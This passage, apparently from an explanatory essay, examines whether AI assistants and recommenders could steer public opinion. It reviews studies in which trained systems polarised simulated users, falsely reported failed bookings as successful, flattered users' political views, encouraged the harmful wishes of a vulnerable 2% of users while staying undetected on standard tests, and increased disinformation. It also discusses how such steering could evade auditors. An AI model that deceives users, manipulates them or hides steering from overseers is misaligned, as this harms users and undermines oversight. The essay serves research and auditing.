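A rough calculation shows how this strategy can increase total clicks. A strongly left-wing user starts with a 40% chance of clicking a left-wing article and a 10% chance of clicking a right-wing one, so each right-wing recommendation loses the system about 0.3 clicks. If eight of them raise the user's chance of clicking left-wing articles to 75%, the highest the simulation allowed, the system loses 2.4 clicks and then gains 5.25 over the last 15 recommendations. But a crude alternative, which recommended at random for the first third of the session and then stuck with the most successful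 source, earned a similar reward. Training led to the polarising strategy even though it had little advantage over the crude one.

A similar incentive had nearly the opposite effect on simulated users in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022). These users chose less randomly when they had certain tastes, which made them easier to satisfy. A recommender trained on long-term engagement drove users' preferences toward one of those tastes. It scored higher on engagement than a recommender that optimized only one step ahead (7.49 against 5.71), but the items its users chose scored lower when judged by their original preferences (−0.08 against 1.99).

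So the same kind of objective can push people's preferences apart or draw them together, depending on which preferences are easiest to satisfy and how people react to what they see. Both results depend on assumptions about simulated users. Carroll and colleagues started with simulated users whose tastes were already similar, and deliberately chose a setting where the incentive to shift preferences would be visible.

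Language models can learn to exploit users' reactions too. Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained small models on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users (*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, 2024). The main model learned to claim that a booking had succeeded when the booking tool had failed, and to agree strongly with whatever users already thought when they asked about politics. Such flattery doesn't promote any single position. It might harden divisions, although the experiment on strengthening people's attitudes found no detectable effect.

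The models also learned whom to target. Williams and colleagues set up simulated therapy conversations so that only 2% of users would give good ratings to a chatbot that encouraged their harmful wishes. The model learned to recognise these users and encourage those wishes, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. Its scores on standard tests for flattery and toxic language did not change.

Attempts to prevent such behaviour had mixed results. Filtering harmful conversations out of the training data stopped the booking assistant from lying about failed bookings, but it then learned to talk users out of travelling. Williams and colleagues also tried rewarding outcomes up to ten steps ahead, which added no significant harm. They attribute this to unstable training, so more stable training might give a different result.

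El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained models on a task much closer to promotion. Two models wrote competing messages for a product, a political candidate or a news story, and 20 simulated people chose the one they preferred. El and Zou then trained the models on the winning messages. In the election task, this raised the models' win rate against the untrained version by 2.4 to 4.9 percentage points. It also raised the share of messages containing disinformation, from 5.7% to about 7% for the Qwen model and from 5.1% to 6.4% for Llama.

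Deception did not always increase. On the social media task, the share of messages containing disinformation rose from 1.7% to as much as 4.8% for Qwen but fell from 7.8% to as little as 5.5% for Llama. El and Zou checked one result with real people, who preferred the trained Llama model's sales pitch in 56% of 925 comparisons. Training on a simulated audience had improved the model's pitches to real people, at least for selling electronics.

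Companies do train deployed systems on users' behaviour. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes a chat model whose reward depends partly on other models' predictions of how users will behave. Those models learn from real conversations, but their predictions are secondary because data on users' behaviour are noisy. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) reports tests on Pinterest that rewarded recommendations for leading to deeper use of the site. One such reward increased the number of weekly users by 0.1%. These systems have the incentive that the simulations explore, but this doesn't show they have learned to change what people want.

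### A goal about the population

There is very little evidence that any AI system pursues a goal for a whole population across separate conversations. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) warns that systems might gradually shift users' preferences toward commercially or politically valuable ends, a process it calls "preference laundering". The warning is about what could happen, and it doesn't depend on the system having a goal for society.

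The learned strategies above are only weak evidence for such a goal. Kasirzadeh and Evans's recommender and Williams and colleagues' chatbots earned their rewards from one user at a time. A reward summed over individuals resembles the score for promotion, so it can produce agreement or disagreement only as a side effect. A system trained this way would have no reason to give one resident different advice because of what other residents think.

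Researchers could test whether an assistant has a goal about the population by giving it the same user and the same question several times, changing only what it knows about everyone else's opinions. If the assistant is only biased or trying to please the user, its advice should stay roughly the same. If it pushed the charge hardest when support was just below half, that would suggest a goal about the population, but it wouldn't prove one, because an assistant might mention a policy more often just because it is in the news.

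### Which aim would it choose?

An AI system with political goals might want to promote a policy, but it could also benefit from keeping the public divided. *Polarization by Design* (Kunievsky, 2025) shows why with a model of a ruling elite that uses AI to make persuasion cheaper. The elite could be a government or a party, and the same reasoning would apply to an AI system with its own goals.

Whichever of two policies has majority support takes effect, and if support is exactly even, the elite's preferred policy does. At the start of each period, the elite learns which policy it now wants, but it doesn't know which it will want in the next period. It can then pay to change the share of the public that supports each policy, and large changes cost disproportionately more than small ones.

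In an example with invented numbers, a congestion charge has 65% support, and the elite currently wants it. Getting its preferred policy is worth 100 to the elite in each of two equally weighted periods. Changing support by x percentage points subtracts x²/4 from the elite's payoff, so a 10-point change subtracts 25 and a 20-point change subtracts 100. In the second period, the elite is equally likely to want the charge or to want it gone.

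The elite does best by lowering support for the charge, even though it wants the charge. Lowering support from 65% to 60% costs 6 now and keeps a majority in favor. If the elite later wants to drop the charge, it will have to move opinion by 10 points, at a cost of 25. Had it left support at 65%, it would have to move opinion by 15 points, at a cost of 56.

The table gives the elite's total expected payoff for several levels of support it could choose in the first period. In the last column, a rival with the opposite preferences takes over in the second period and can change opinion at the same cost.

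| Support for the charge after the first period | No rival | Rival in the second period |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 144 | 44 |
| 60% | 181 | 94 |
| 65% (no change) | 172 | 100 |
| 70% | 144 | 144 |

When the elite has a rival, it raises support to 70%. At 65%, the rival could overturn the majority at a cost of 56 and gain a policy worth 100. At 70%, overturning it would cost 100, so the rival would gain nothing overall. Kunievsky calls such positions "semi-locks". The public becomes more united because the elite is protecting its policy from the next government.

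Kunievsky proves that a single elite never moves opinion away from an even split, over any number of periods, and that it moves opinion toward the split faster when persuasion is cheaper. The elite may also leave opinion unchanged. In the example, it would do so if it started with 90% support, because creating a division would cost too much.

In Kunievsky's simulations with two rivals and a long horizon, the rivals may preserve a large majority when persuasion is expensive, but opinion again converges on an even split when persuasion is very cheap. In the example, near-unanimous support is quite safe because moving 50 points costs 625. If that cost fell below 100, a rival could profitably overturn even unanimous support, so there would be no point in building a large majority.

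Kunievsky defines polarization as closeness to an even split, regardless of how extreme people's opinions are or how they feel about each other. A city divided 50–50 over a policy that nobody cares about counts as completely polarized. This definition fits Tomlinson and Benson's measure, D. If N residents each always choose one of two policies and a share p choose the charge, then D = 2N²p(1 − p), which is largest when p is one half. In Kunievsky's model, the elite creates disagreement because disagreement makes later promotion easier.

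This result depends on a divided public being easy to persuade. In the model, the cost of persuasion depends only on how many people change sides, which is plausible if most people near the dividing line are undecided. If the two halves are committed and distrust each other, persuading even a few people to switch could be harder than before they divided, and the elite would have paid to divide a public that it then can't steer.

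The elite also has to be uncertain about its own future aims. If it knew it would always want the charge and had no rival, it would leave support at 65%. Starting from 35%, it would raise support only to the 50% it needs. A system with a fixed goal and no opponent therefore has reason to choose promotion. One that expects its goal to change has reason to keep people divided, and one that expects opposition has reason to build a consensus around its own position.

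### The argument for population-level steering

For an AI system to steer a population toward a goal of its own, four things would have to be true:

1. Many people get suggestions from the system, or from similar systems, and the suggestions lean the same way.
2. The system has a stable objective about the population.
3. It can find out which menus serve that objective.
4. The people who could stop it don't notice.

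People use different assistants, which don't always favour the same options. Given the same two flights, the models in Wu and colleagues' experiment differed by up to 55 percentage points in how often they chose the sponsored one. Larger models treated users better in the Claude and Gemini families and worse in the Grok, Qwen, DeepSeek and Llama families. Biases in different directions would partly cancel out across a population. But it would be unwise to rely on this, because 18 of the 23 models mostly favoured the sponsor and the Dutch chatbots tended to recommend the same two parties. Few people ask an assistant how to vote, which is a better reason to doubt the first premise, at least for politics.

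The second premise has the least support. An assistant can lean consistently toward certain options without having an objective, and in the experiments where systems learned to steer, they were rewarded for success with individual users. More capable systems might acquire broader goals, but showing that one had would take evidence of the kind described above. The company that runs an assistant could also supply the objective. The argument would then not require the AI to have a goal of its own, and responsibility would be easier to assign.

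A system trying to learn which menus work is limited more by what it can observe than by the number of people it needs. A standard test comparing two groups needs about 39,000 people in each to detect a one-point shift in support for an evenly contested policy, and about 3.9 million in each to detect a shift of a tenth of a point. A service with hundreds of millions of users could run either test. But an assistant can observe what people ask and click, and seldom how they vote. A resident who stops asking about the congestion charge may have made up their mind or lost interest. Averages can also hide who is being affected. In the Pinterest tests, overall engagement rose while the trends for less committed users were negative.

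Outsiders can detect a strong lean by asking an assistant the same questions many times, as the Dutch data protection authority did. This is a serious obstacle to steering a whole population, because the lean has to appear in many answers to have much effect. The vulnerable users in Williams and colleagues' experiment were harder to find because they made up only 2% of users, so an auditor who tried 200 random profiles would expect to include four of them. But manipulating 2% of users would probably change too few votes to affect an election unless it was close.

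Companies may be less able to detect steering than their access to the data suggests. *TourMart* (2026), which examines travel assistants, points out that the usual commercial test measures whether customers book. On that test, a message that steers someone to a worse trip with a higher commission can look exactly like one that finds them a better trip. According to *TourMart*, no travel platform publishes a measure that would distinguish the two. Most users don't notice steering either, so detection depends largely on outside auditors knowing what to look for.

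### What an AI changes in the theorem's assumptions

Tomlinson and Benson's influencer knows everyone's preferences, adds options from a fixed pool and shows everybody the same menu. None of these conditions holds for an AI assistant, which can also try one menu, see what happens and try another.

Being able to estimate preferences easily doesn't change the theorem, but it makes the theorem's assumption of perfect knowledge more realistic. Carroll and colleagues trained a model on 7,500 simulated histories, each with ten menus and choices, and it predicted users' next preferences almost as well as a method that was given the exact way those preferences changed. The model relied on an assumed rule for how people choose from a menu. It still worked when that rule was somewhat inaccurate, but nobody knows how inaccurate such rules are for real people.

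Repeated testing can replace only some of the computation. Testing every list of up to three options from a pool of 100 would take about 6.5 billion participants, with 39,000 people for each of the 166,751 lists. In the easy cases of promotion, the influencer can test the options one at a time with about 4 million people. An influencer seeking agreement or disagreement can't use this shortcut and would have to rely on a choice model to predict correctly how options combine.

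Personalised menus can make both agreement and disagreement easier to achieve, as in the example with the two commuters, but they also make testing harder because each group needs its own tests. Wu and colleagues found that models already vary their recommendations with a user's apparent wealth, so an influencer wouldn't have to build this ability from scratch.

The problem changes most when the assistant can word options freely, because it can then write new ones instead of choosing from a pool. In the example with Ana and Ben, if it could adjust an option's appeal through its description, it could write one option with a weight of 11 instead of searching for several whose weights add up to 11. In the promotion example, it could likewise write a single decoy with a strength of 92.

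No experiment has shown that a chatbot can control an option's appeal so precisely. Getting the appeal roughly right would be enough to produce agreement, but not enough in the promotion example. However, an assistant that can argue for the target directly has no reason to use the decoy.
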